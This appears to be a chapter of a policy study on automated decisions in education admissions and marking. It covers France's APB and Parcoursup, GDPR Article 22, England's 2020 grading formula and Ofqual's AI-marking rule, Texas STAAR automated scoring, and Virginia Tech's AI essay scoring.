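The CNIL received a complaint about APB in November 2016. In March 2017 it sent inspectors to Toulouse, where a public engineering institute ran the website. French law at the time prohibited any decision with legal effects on a person that rested solely on automated processing meant to profile them or assess their personality. The CNIL's president, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, found in *Décision n° MED-2017-053 du 30 août 2017* (2017) that APB broke this rule.

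The regulator reasoned that the program built a profile of each applicant from the three criteria and sent out offers automatically, and that universities had no control over the result. An applicant whom the program ranked too low could not get onto the course by any other route, so the ranking had legal effects. When applicants complained, the ministry replied that the course was full and listed the criteria, without looking at the case again or telling them that an algorithm had ranked them.

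The ministry had three months to stop making decisions this way and, in particular, to provide human intervention that could take account of applicants' observations. It also had to give applicants, on request, enough information to understand and challenge the program's logic.

Frédérique Vidal, the higher education minister, responded that ending the lottery was now a legal obligation, according to the AFP news agency report *Etudes supérieures* (2017). The CNIL had objected that no person took part, but it had not said the lottery must end, and it might have accepted one followed by a real review of complaints. The case against the lottery itself came from the administrative courts. In September 2017 a court in Bordeaux ordered the city's university to admit three sports science applicants who had lost the draw, because drawing lots had no proper legal basis.

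According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ruled in December that no legal principle forbade drawing lots. But it also held that the existing law allowed this only exceptionally, to separate a limited number of candidates. The 2015 draw involved 40,000 people, which would be hard to call a limited number.

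### What a person could have added

Suppose Manon loses the draw and complains to an official. The official might discover that the website recorded the wrong district, or that she supports a younger brother and should have ranked level with Inès. The rules also accepted medical reasons for studying in a different district, and she might have one. Any system with several hundred thousand applicants will contain mistakes like these, and officials who listen to complaints are well placed to find them.

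If the records are right, though, the official has no reason to prefer Manon to Lucas, because the law ruled out comparing their marks or their suitability for psychology. The official could admit her only by taking the place from Lucas, who won it fairly, or by finding an extra place for whoever complains. Wider discretion would have brought back the favours that APB had ended.

Human intervention in APB could therefore only correct factual errors, because the criteria left no room for judgement. Most applicants' complaint was that the state ignored everything they had done at school, which only parliament could change. The CNIL's less famous order to explain the program would probably have helped more people. If Hugo had understood the ranking, he could have decided whether two unlikely attempts to get into a preparatory class were worth the risk.

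### Parcoursup puts teachers in charge

The law of 8 March 2018 changed the criteria and created a new platform called Parcoursup. Applicants now made up to ten choices without ranking them. For each oversubscribed non-selective degree, the head of the institution had to decide who got in, based on how well each applicant's plans, earlier studies and skills fitted the course.

The head of the institution appoints a review commission, which sets detailed criteria within the general ones shown to applicants, examines the files and proposes a response to each. The institution can't reject applicants to a non-selective degree outright. It can accept them, accept them on condition that they take extra classes, or put them on a waiting list. A national program then adjusts the order of applicants to meet quotas for students with grants and students from other districts, and sends out the offers.

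With the CNIL's decision in mind, the government argued in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 9* (2018) that no algorithm could apply the new test alone, because the fit between a person and a course can't be reduced to numbers and depends heavily on motivation. Teachers would therefore have to deliberate. A Senate committee feared that universities would instead let their local algorithms decide without anyone intervening.

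Commissions may use such algorithms but are not required to. The ministry offers a spreadsheet with one row for each applicant. The commission sets weights for school marks and for written assessments by teachers at the applicant's school, and the spreadsheet calculates a provisional order. It also has a compulsory column for a mark based on reading the file, and a member who raises a mark by hand must leave a comment. The ethics committee that monitors Parcoursup objected to the word "algorithm" for what it considered an ordinary spreadsheet, and insisted that the law required commissions to examine each file individually.

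Any commission would struggle to do that for a popular course. At three minutes each, 5,000 files would take 250 hours. Six members sharing them equally would each need about 42 hours, on top of their teaching, in a period that can be as short as a few weeks.

### The ruling of April 2020

The 2018 law exempted universities from publishing their local algorithms, to keep commissions' deliberations secret like those of an exam jury. Applicants could ask for the criteria and the reasons only after they had been rejected. The students' union UNEF sued to see the algorithms and lost before the Conseil d'État in 2019. It then challenged the exemption before the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution.

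The Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* upheld the exemption, partly because Parcoursup was not fully automated. A university could choose whether to use an algorithm, and if it did, its decision on an application "cannot be exclusively based on an algorithm". The commission and then the head of the institution had to assess the application's merits.

The ruling added the condition that every institution must publish, after each year's admissions, the criteria it used and, where relevant, how much it relied on algorithmic processing. This condition is based on the public's right under the Declaration of 1789 to hold officials to account. Applicants still can't demand the weights before they apply, when the information would be most useful.

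Institutions did start to publish reports on their admissions criteria. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur's *Parcoursup, bilan de la procédure d'admission 2020* announced nearly 13,000 for that year. The Académie de Lille's *Mémo Rapport public*, an education district's instructions for the 2025 round, requires reports to state whether a course used algorithmic processing, and tells staff to pick one of the wordings provided. From that statement, an applicant can learn whether an algorithm was used but not whether anybody read the file.

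### How much the commissions read

Five weeks before the ruling, the national auditors at the Cour des comptes had reported in *Un premier bilan de l'accès à l'enseignement supérieur* (2020) that commissions increasingly left the ranking to software. In courses with thousands of applications, people intervened only marginally. In 2019 a third of courses used the ministry's spreadsheet, but these courses had two thirds of the applicants. (The ethics committee put the share of courses at half.) Some commissions used software of their own, and some small courses ranked everyone by hand.

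The auditors had the full data on applicants and final rankings, so they trained a machine-learning model to work out which facts about applicants best explained each course's order. They published results for four very popular courses:

| Estimated share of the ranking explained by | Law degree 1 | Law degree 2 | Preparatory class 1 | Preparatory class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and school assessments | 90% | 80% | 76% | 60% |
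| Motivation statement | 0% | 0% | 1% | 30% |
| All criteria that are easy to automate | 97% | 88% | 81% | 60% |

The Cour des comptes concluded that the first law degree had almost certainly ranked its applicants entirely by computer. It was right not to claim certainty, because a professor who read every file but cared only about marks would produce much the same pattern. The model fitted the two preparatory classes much less well than the law degrees, so the figures for those classes are rougher.

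The zeros for motivation are more damaging because the government had told parliament that software could never decide alone when so much depended on motivation. Applicants had to write a statement of up to 1,500 characters for every choice, but the auditors found that commissions almost never considered these statements. Without motivation, what remains is mostly marks, which a spreadsheet can process very well.

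Some commissions added criteria that are harder to defend. Up to a fifth of the commissions for the most crowded non-selective degrees considered which school an applicant came from, sometimes judging the school by its reputation. The auditors compared schools' marking with their pupils' exam results and found that reputation was a poor guide to how strictly a school marked. They proposed hiding the school's name and correcting marks directly for the school's strictness. Six years later, a parliamentary report again proposed removing the name, according to AFP's *Parcoursup, une "réussite technologique" mais un "échec politique", selon un rapport parlementaire* (2026).

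The CPU, which represents university presidents, reaffirmed its confidence in the teaching teams in *Rapport de la Cour des comptes sur la loi ORE* (2020) and pointed out that the court's report covered only a short period. The teachers did exercise judgement, but mostly when they chose the weights. After that, they might discuss only a few files with missing marks.

Setting weights may be a sensible use of the commissions' time. Dawes's results at Oregon suggest that people are better at choosing what to count than at adding it up for each applicant. The deans of sports science, the subject with the most lottery losers, took the idea furthest. They agreed on a national scoring system and published it, so applicants could see in advance how many points each subject was worth. But the law promised individual examination, and a commission that only sets weights doesn't provide it. With limited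 time, commissions could at least read the files near the likely cut-off, as Texas did with its borderline applicants.

The ranking also matters less than it seems for many non-selective degrees, which eventually offer a place to everyone on their waiting list. The risk of an unread file is greatest in crowded courses, which have the least time to read files.

The rule was hard to enforce. The CNIL considered Parcoursup lawful on the assumption that no commission fully automated its work. In 2019, one of its officials told the Senate that the CNIL wasn't completely certain of this and lacked the means to check every institution.

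Later evidence is mostly about transparency. News Tank's *Parcoursup : Continuer à améliorer la transparence des critères de classement* (2024) reported that the chair of the ethics committee, Gilles Roussel, was still asking for clearer ranking criteria and more support for commissions. The ministry told the Assemblée nationale that commissions now publish the weight of each group of criteria, and cited a 2025 poll in which 76% of pupils found the procedure clear and 53% found it transparent. A poll can't establish whether teachers opened the files, because pupils have no way of knowing. An audit could sample files from crowded courses and check how often reading them changed an applicant's position.

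The lottery may not have disappeared completely. Isabelle Valentin, an opposition member of parliament, claimed in *Opacité et caractère arbitraire des algorithmes de la plateforme Parcoursup* that some commissions had admitted drawing lots between applicants whose files were too similar. She gave no details, and the government never answered her question.

### From a French ban to a European one

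APB broke a rule that dates from France's data protection law of January 1978. Under that law, no administrative or private decision involving an assessment of human behaviour could be based solely on an automated profile, and court judgments could not be based on one even in part. The European Union adopted a similar rule in a 1995 directive and then in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

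Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 also came up in the 2020 dispute over England's exam grades.

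In June 2018, three months after the law that created Parcoursup, France used the second exception to let public bodies make individual decisions by algorithm alone. These bodies must tell the person that an algorithm made the decision, be able to explain in detail how the program works, and have a human decide any appeal. The Conseil constitutionnel added that a program that rewrites its own rules without the administration's control can't be the sole basis for a decision.

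A simple ranking program like APB could probably meet these conditions if officials explained it and reviewed complaints properly. The education law is now the main barrier to allocating French university places by algorithm alone. The government made this point in 2018, when it assured parliament that the new general freedom would not allow a "new APB".

### When a score counts as the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for institutions to avoid Article 22 by having somebody approve whatever the software produces. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency.

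A bank had refused a loan to a person with a poor SCHUFA score. When the person asked how the agency had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that it merely supplied information and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank that made the decision couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, had no duty to. The court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so people are protected without having to invoke it.

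The same reasoning could apply to a French law degree whose commission nearly always adopts the spreadsheet's order. The auditors had already questioned in 2020 whether such rankings complied with Article 22, and the judgment strengthens that doubt. But unlike the bank, a commission chooses its own weights and can explain them, so the gap that worried the court is much narrower. A university that bought a score from an outside company would be closer to the bank's position.

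The judgment leaves open how much reliance is too much. A commission that moves 2% of applicants may have exercised real judgement on every file and found little to change, or it may have read only 2% of the files. A court couldn't tell which from the share of changes alone, so it would need to know what the members read and whether they felt free to disagree.

### Britain relaxes the rule, and the EU considers it

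The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The European Commission proposed a smaller change to the EU version in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify digital law.

| Rule | When a significant decision may be solely automated | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Only if necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision; where a law authorises it, that law sets the safeguards |
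| UK, 2025 Act | Generally, except that strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity | An explanation, a chance to comment, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| Commission proposal, 2025 | In the same three cases, but a contract can justify automation even if a human could have decided | The same as under Article 22 |

The British Act puts human review after the decision instead of before it. A university could let software reject applicants on their grades without first finding a legal exception, as long as it told them and had a person reconsider when asked. Only applicants who complained would get this retrospective review, and the American insurance cases suggest that few people do. But the Act states more clearly what counts as a human decision. It treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone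 judging this has to consider how far the decision rests on profiling.

The Commission's proposal would make less difference to admissions. It would settle whether automation can ever be "necessary" for a contract when a person could do the same work. That matters a great deal to lenders and perhaps to private colleges, but public universities usually admit students under a statute rather than a contract. The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

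The British approach would have been almost enough for an applicant like Manon. She would have learned that a program ranked her and could have had a person check the facts. That approach offers less when a trained model has marked an applicant down, because the reviewer may have no better way to judge the application than to look at the score again.

### What the AI Act asks of admissions systems

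The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the system as well as the decision. It classes AI as high-risk if it determines admission to education or assigns people to institutions. The developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the university must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those staff must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

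For admissions, the Act requires that a person be able to intervene, but not that a person decide each application. Data protection law determines when someone must intervene. The Act comes closest to requiring a human decision in every case for software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

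The Act also covers less than its list of uses suggests. It defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. It would clearly cover a program like GRADE, which learned from a committee's past decisions, but probably not APB or a commission's spreadsheet, even though they have ranked far more people. The distinction has some logic, since a list of weights is much easier to inspect than a trained model. But APB's rules were simple too, and applicants spent years without a full account of them.

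The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as admissions.

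## English exam grades: a formula withdrawn and a rule for AI marking

In August 2020 England used a formula to set the grades that decide who goes to university, and abandoned it four days after students saw their results. Its exam regulator, Ofqual, has since ruled that AI may not be the only marker of a student's work. Texas, by contrast, lets software score most of the written answers in its state reading tests.

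### Why England needed a formula

Most English university applicants take A-levels, usually in three subjects, at 18. They apply months before the exams, and universities make conditional offers, such as a place if the student gets an A and two Bs. Results come out in mid-August, and a student who misses the offer by one grade may lose the place.

On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of COVID-19. Students were to receive the grade they would most likely have achieved if the exams had gone ahead, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). For each subject, schools sent the exam boards a grade for every student and a ranking of the class.

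Under the teachers' grades, about 38% of entries would have received an A or A* (the top grade), compared with 25% in 2019. Even honest predictions can be too high overall. A teacher with three students who each have a 60% chance of an A may reasonably predict an A for all three, although on average fewer than two will get one. Ofqual wanted grades to mean roughly the same as in other years, so it had the exam boards adjust the teachers' grades.

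### How the formula graded a class

For each grade in each subject at each school, the formula that Ofqual published can be simplified to:

P = C + r × (q − p)

C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in the previous three years. Ofqual predicted results from students' earlier exams, mostly GCSEs taken at 16. q is the share of this year's class predicted to get the grade, and p is the same figure for the school's past students. r is the share of this year's class whose earlier results Ofqual could trace. P is the share of this year's class who will get the grade. If this year's class is as strong as earlier ones, q equals p and the school gets its old results again.

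Suppose a class has 25 students, and Ofqual can trace the earlier results of 20 of them, so r is 0.8:

| Grade | Past results (C) | Expected of past students (p) | Expected of this class (q) | Formula (P) | Students, by formula | Students, by teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% | 1 | 2 |
| A | 16% | 15% | 20% | 20% | 5 | 6 |
| B | 32% | 30% | 35% | 36% | 9 | 10 |
| C | 28% | 30% | 25% | 24% | 6 | 5 |
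| D | 12% | 15% | 10% | 8% | 2 | 1 |
| E | 8% | 5% | 5% | 8% | 2 | 1 |

The board then goes down the teachers' rank order and hands out the grades. The student ranked first gets the A*, the next five get an A, and so on. The student ranked eighth, whom the teachers had put down for an A, gets a B. In all, nine of the 25 get a lower grade than their teachers gave them. (The real procedure also made small adjustments to keep national results steady.)

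The Oregon formula scored applicants on their own grades and test scores. Ofqual's formula counted a student's own GCSEs only as part of the class's total, and most of the result came from the school's former students. The bottom two students get an E because 8% of earlier students did, whatever these two might have written in an exam.

Ofqual tested its method on data from 2019, when it could compare the output with real results. But no teacher had ranked students that year, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks. The test therefore couldn't show how much harm a poor ranking would do.

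### Small classes kept their teachers' grades

In a class of four, each student is 25% of the total, so past percentages are almost useless. Ofqual therefore averaged the current and past class sizes. If the average was five or below, students kept their teachers' grades. If it was between five and 15, the boards blended the teachers' grades with the formula's. Above 15, the teachers' grades had no effect.

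This was statistically sound, but private schools tend to teach smaller classes and offer more subjects that few students take, such as Latin. Under the formula, the share of entries graded A or A* rose from 2019 by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 points at comprehensives (the ordinary state secondary schools), and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, which often have very large classes.

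Critics also said that the formula was hardest on poorer students, but the evidence is mixed. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) found that the overall adjustments were similar across socio-economic groups. Compared with their teachers' grades, students from better-off areas lost more at A and A*, and poorer students lost more at lower grades. The students with the best complaint are not visible in these group averages. They were outstanding students at schools where nobody had got an A* in three years, and they could hardly get one even if their teachers ranked them first.

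### From results day to withdrawal

Students received their results on Thursday 13 August. The boards had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade, and raised 2.2%.

Ofqual (2020) told head teachers in July that it would not publish the precise details of its method until results day, because some schools might otherwise work out their grades early. Outside statisticians saw the full method only when students had their grades. Ofqual's *Standardising grades in summer 2020* (2020) pointed out that any student could sit an exam in the autumn, but that was too late for a university place that year.

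Scotland had dropped a similar method two days before the English results. The government in London responded by promising that English students could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on Saturday and withdrew them the same evening. Students demonstrated outside the education ministry, many with signs criticizing the algorithm.

On Monday 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way and agreed that each student would receive the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. FE News' *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) also records this rule.

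### The cost of using teachers' grades

The formula had not been harsh overall, since it gave slightly more top grades than the exams had in 2019. Bringing grades back down after its withdrawal took three years:

| Year | How England set A-level grades | Entries graded A or A* |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Exams | 25.2% |
| 2020 | Formula, withdrawn | 27.6% |
| 2020 | Higher of teachers' grade and formula | 38.1% |
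| 2021 | Teachers, with no formula | 44.3% |
| 2022 | Exams, graded leniently | 35.9% |
| 2023 | Exams | 26.5% |

Students who took exams in 2023 now compete for jobs with people who got higher grades in 2021 for similar work. In 2020, the change benefited schools that had made optimistic predictions. Schools that had tried hard to predict their real results gained little, and their students had to compete with those from the optimistic schools.

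UCAS, the national admissions service, estimated that about 15,000 students rejected by their first-choice university now had the grades it required. The government lifted its limit on student numbers so that universities could admit more of them. But universities could not add lecture halls and student housing within a month, and some, including Durham, offered students money to wait a year.

This doesn't show that the formula was fairer, because without exams nobody can know which method came closer to the grades students would have earned. The formula kept the overall national results plausible but harmed individual students, while the teachers' grades broadly helped individual students but made the national results less plausible.

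### Did a person decide the grades?

The formula also raised the question of whether the grades were solely automated decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. The day after the results, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in Britain, reported Ofqual's position that the formula did not make automated decisions because teachers and exam board officers took part in deciding the grades.

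Ofqual had a point, because teachers ranked the students and the formula could not. A different ranking would have changed almost every grade in the class.

Foxglove, a campaign group that supported a student's threatened legal challenge, argued that the grades still broke Article 22. For a large class, the boards used the teachers' ranking in the calculation but ignored the grades the teachers had proposed. In the example, the teachers decided that seven classmates were stronger than the eighth-ranked student and that this student deserved an A, but no person decided that the student deserved a B.

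The critics have the stronger argument. An exam board officer could check that the formula had run correctly, but had no essay or exam paper to look at and no authority to restore the A on its merits. As with the French lottery, a person could correct wrong data and do little else. The government withdrew the formula before any court ruled on the point. Under the test Britain adopted in 2025, Ofqual would have to show that the human involvement was "meaningful", and ranking students while a formula set their grades would probably not be enough.

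### Ofqual's rule on AI marking

The 2020 formula produced grades without marking students' work, because there was none to mark. In September 2023 Ofqual wrote to all awarding organisations, the bodies that issue qualifications in England, to say that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work does not comply with its regulations. Ofqual (2024) repeated this in a policy paper.

Part of the reason is that Ofqual's rules define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", as quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. Ofqual's General Conditions, which every awarding organisation must follow, also require assessors to understand the marking criteria and apply them accurately and consistently. But Ofqual wrote these rules and can change them, so they don't explain why a person should mark.

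Ofqual's other reasons are bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. In January 2026, Ofqual wrote in *Using AI in marking* that AI was "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". It argued that current systems lack true understanding and that even experts find the systems' marks difficult to explain. It also said that students expect trained examiners to read their work.

Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper published at the same time, is more cautious. It accepts that there are principled arguments for AI marks in important exams, given the right safeguards, and notes that the established ways of validating automated marking do not require human-like understanding. They do require more than agreement with human marks, because a program might match examiners closely by rewarding long words, and students would soon learn to use them.

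Williamson cites one study in which the model GPT-4o predicted the ethnicity of an essay's writer better than it predicted the essay's score. That is a good reason to test for bias, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result is little evidence of how well the models of late 2026 would mark. Human marking is also a weak benchmark. In 2018 Ofqual estimated that students had a 96% chance of getting the grade a senior examiner would have given in mathematics, but only a 52% chance in combined English language and literature.

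Some of Williamson's objections would remain even if the models improved. Many examiners are working teachers who use what they learn from marking in their own teaching. A system that no longer employed them would also gradually lose people able to check the machine. A program trained on past marks would keep applying the standards of the year those marks came from.

AI marking also makes appeals harder. A student in England can ask for a review of a mark, but the reviewer may change it only to correct an error, not because another mark would also have been reasonable. With a human marker, schools and exam boards broadly know what counts as an error. Ofqual admits that much more work is needed to settle what a review would mean for an AI mark. One simple solution would be for a person to mark the whole answer afresh.

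Ofqual does support using AI to train markers and to check their work. An exam board could have software mark every script in the background and send a senior examiner those where its mark differs widely from the human marker's. The rule doesn't cover programs whose marking rules are all set by human experts and that can't adapt beyond them, because Ofqual doesn't count these as AI. A computer may therefore still mark multiple-choice answers. The 2020 formula would probably not have counted as AI under this definition either.

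Ofqual replaced the policy paper on 16 July 2026. The new version puts more emphasis on innovation and economic growth, but Ofqual said in its announcement that its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children.

The industry wants to move faster. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* described a project in which AI marks matched benchmark marks on more than 91% of tens of thousands of answers, and the system referred low-confidence answers to people. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many marks each answer was worth, since matching the benchmark is much easier on a one-mark question than on an essay.

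Ofqual has not decided how much human involvement would be enough. AI saves almost nothing if an examiner re-marks every script, but students may feel that no one has marked their work if examiners only watch the statistics. Texas has tried something in between.

### Texas lets software score first

Texas tests its pupils each year with the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). The results affect the pupils and help determine each school's A to F rating from the state. A redesign in 2023 multiplied the number of written answers by six or seven, and the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers that year. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state expected to need fewer than 2,000 after it introduced an automated scoring engine in December 2023.

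Texas's automated scoring engine learns from answers that people have already scored. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the engine scores every answer written in English. At least 25% of those answers then go to a person, whose score replaces the engine's. People score all the answers in the Spanish tests.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* explains how the agency chooses which answers human scorers mark. About 10% are a random sample, which the agency uses to monitor the engine and retrain it during the testing season. The others are answers that look unusual or whose engine scores have the lowest confidence, often because they fall between two marks. The human scorers do not see the engine's score. An essay of fewer than nine words automatically gets a zero without a human reading it.

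That spring the engine alone scored about 72% of nearly 9.7 million reading and writing answers. The agency told Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, that its system "keeps human judgment at the center of scoring". But the system scores most answers autonomously and escalates the difficult ones to people.

The agency found that every question met its standards in 2024. One standard is that the engine must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with each other. If two human scorers would give the same mark to 75% of essays, the engine can differ from a human scorer on 25% and still pass. This is a reasonable standard for comparing school districts, but it won't reassure a pupil whose essay is in that 25%.

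### Zeros and rescores

Superintendents soon complained about the number of zeros. Stephanie Elizalde, who ran the Dallas schools, told NBC DFW that between 45 and 50% of pupils were scoring zero on written answers, depending on the grade level. The agency blamed other causes, including the many pupils retaking the first tests that the engine scored. The marking rules also make zeros common, because an essay that gets no marks for its ideas gets none for its language, whether a person or the engine scores it.

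A district can ask for a person to rescore an answer. The fee was $50 in 2024, and the state waives it if the score changes. Requests to rescore written answers on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores, about one for every five requests.

The engine had given 58% of the scores the state raised, and people had given 42%. If the engine was still scoring about 72% of all answers, human scores were nearly twice as likely as the engine's to need raising. The comparison is not quite fair to the human scorers, because they get the borderline answers and districts choose which scores to challenge. Still, the figures don't support the common assumption that the software is the main source of mistakes. In September 2026, 11 districts had scores corrected in another review, and The Texas Tribune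 reported that the engine had scored none of those answers.

The right to a rescore also helps some pupils more than others. In 2025 Dallas asked for more than 5,400 rescores, and about 35% went up, according to *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, an article by the teachers' association ATPE. At $50 each, the unsuccessful requests would have cost the district roughly $175,000, a risk a poorer district might not take. Districts also have no reason to challenge a score that is too high, so rescoring mostly corrects scores that are too low. *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (News-Journal, 2025) reported that the new scores arrive weeks after the school year ends, and until then some pupils believe they have failed.

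The agency estimates that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. That is about $2 to $3 for each of the seven million answers the engine scored alone in 2024. A cheaper improvement would be for a person to rescore every answer that leaves a pupil just below a pass, without waiting for the district to ask or pay.

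### Who could change each rule

Ministers and Ofqual withdrew the English formula in four days because they could act without a new law. The exam boards had calculated grades under Ofqual's *Requirements for the calculation of results in summer 2020* (2020), which Ofqual had the power to amend. The formula had also hurt students in every part of the country on the same morning, a few weeks before the university term began. Teachers' grades were available as a replacement because every school had already submitted them.

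Ofqual can also change its rule on AI marking by itself, and it wrote in its 2024 paper that it may amend its rules if it considers that appropriate. It has no deadline for deciding. Awarding organisations can press for a change, but they must comply with the rule in the meantime.

In Texas, the state agency that introduced the engine can withdraw it. School districts challenged computer scoring in court, and their *Amended Petition for Declaratory Judgment and Application for Temporary Injunctive Relief* (2024) argued that the state's education commissioner had introduced it without making sure that the results would still be valid and reliable. The case delayed the 2024 school ratings until an appeals court allowed the state to release them in July 2025, The Texas Tribune reported. The engine kept scoring tests throughout. Even a commissioner who wanted to return to human scoring would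 have to find the money and recruit thousands of scorers before the next spring's tests.

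## Application essays: an AI model as the second reader

American universities decide for themselves how much of the scoring of application essays to give to a computer, whereas government bodies decide how much of an English A-level or a Texas reading test a computer may mark. In autumn 2025, Virginia Tech began using an AI model in place of one of the two people who scored each essay. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) had been using automated essay scores since 2019, but this became widely known only in 2025.

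### Virginia Tech's new rule

First-year applicants to Virginia Tech write four short answers, about community service, inclusion of others, leadership and a personal goal. The university's *Ut Prosim Profile*, the page that sets the questions, limits each answer to 120 words. Until 2025, two people scored every answer on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores were more than four points apart. Under the new rule, one person and the AI model each score the answer, and another person reads it if the scores are more than two points apart.

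Virginia Tech announced the change before applications opened that August. It had received 57,622 first-year applications in the previous cycle, 10.2% more than the year before and a record for the fifth year running. It had about 7,000 places to fill. Gecker (2025) reported in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* that even with 200 readers, the university was notifying applicants later and later.

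Those applicants wrote roughly 230,000 answers. At two minutes each, reading all of them once takes about 7,700 hours, close to the 8,000 hours that Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment at Virginia Tech, expected to save. The actual saving depends on how often the model and the human reader disagree. If their scores differed by more than two points on a fifth of the answers, the extra readings would take about 1,500 hours.

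The table applies both rules to three invented answers. A person gives the second score under the old rule, and the model gives it under the new one. For simplicity, the table uses the same second score for both.

| Answer | First reader's score | Second score | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear account of organising a food drive | 8 | 7 | No extra reader | No extra reader |
| A charming but vague answer about leading a team | 9 | 6 | No extra reader | Another person reads it |
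| A plain account of translating for grandparents in hospital, which deserves a 10 | 5 | 5 | No extra reader | No extra reader |

The new rule handles the vague answer better because a three-point gap now brings in another person. It doesn't help the applicant who translated for their grandparents, and even a threshold of zero wouldn't, because the two scores agree. A tired reader might have missed the leadership in that answer because the applicant never used the word, and the model might have missed it because it scores leadership by clubs and job titles.

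Under the old rule, two human readers must sometimes have made the same mistake too. A model trained on past scores should be good at catching a reader's occasional lapses, but it would probably reproduce the habits that most readers shared, as the St George's program did, and so agree with a reader who has them.

### Three models and a vote

The university's descriptions of the model don't quite match. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* refer to a single large language model that its researchers trained and tested, and Gecker reported that it had learned from past essays and the scoring guide. But soon after the announcement, Espinoza said in an interview that the team had moved away from a supervised model, one trained on examples with known scores, and had found that three language models voting on each score gave the best results. Espinoza did not explain what happens if all three scores differ.

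A vote among three models helps most when they make different mistakes. If each model misjudges 10% of essays, independently of the others, at least two of the three will be wrong on 2.8%. If they all misjudge the same essays, the vote is still wrong on 10%.

*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) suggests that language models often share mistakes. It compared 18 models with human raters on 1,000 essays, without giving the models any scored examples. Each model made few large errors, but those errors tended to occur on the same essays.

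The models also gave too many middling scores. They gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people had scored 6, the top score, and 2.15 to essays that people had scored 1. If Virginia Tech's model did the same on its 12-point scale, it might give an outstanding answer an 8. A human reader who correctly gave that answer a 12 would then trigger another reading, while one who wrongly gave it a 7 would not. Virginia Tech could correct for this by adjusting the model's scores to match past human scores, and may have done so.

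### What the university has published about bias

Virginia Tech says that its researchers, led by psychologist Louis Hickman, tested the model for accuracy and fairness over three years. Espinoza said that the three-model vote produced the least bias and the least disagreement with human readers, and promised research papers. The announcement and the FAQs contain no figures for bias or disagreement.

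Hickman also co-wrote an earlier study, *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*. It drew on more than 300,000 applications from 2008 and 2009, according to the University of Colorado Boulder. Admissions officers scored a sample of short essays for seven traits, including intrinsic motivation. The study is useful background, but its applicants wrote long before today's chatbots existed and answered a different question.

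Virginia Tech removes names and other identifying details before anyone reads the answers, but the answers can still reveal a lot about the applicant. One question asks whether the applicant, or someone they know, has ever been excluded, which invites people to mention their race, religion or disability.

Style can also reveal a writer's background. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) tested GPT-4o on a public collection of more than 25,000 student essays. The model often correctly predicted whether English was the writer's first language. Its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. Virginia Tech's system may do better, and the university could show whether it does by publishing, for each group of applicants, how far the model's scores differed from those of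 careful human readers.

### Do people alone decide?

Virginia Tech says that the model only confirms a human reader's score and that admissions staff make every final decision. Its spokesperson, Mark Owczarski, went further in WSLS's *VT to incorporate AI in its admissions process* (2025), saying that decisions about "grading and scoring are by people and people alone".

That is hard to reconcile with the university's account, in which the model scores every answer. Suppose a reader gives an answer 9, the model gives it 6, and another person then gives it 7. Even if the university discards the model's score and uses only the human ones, the applicant will probably end up with less than the 9 they would have received without the model.

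The model has a different influence when it agrees with the reader, because its agreement in effect limits the essay to one human reading, as the software did for most mammograms in the Swedish trial.
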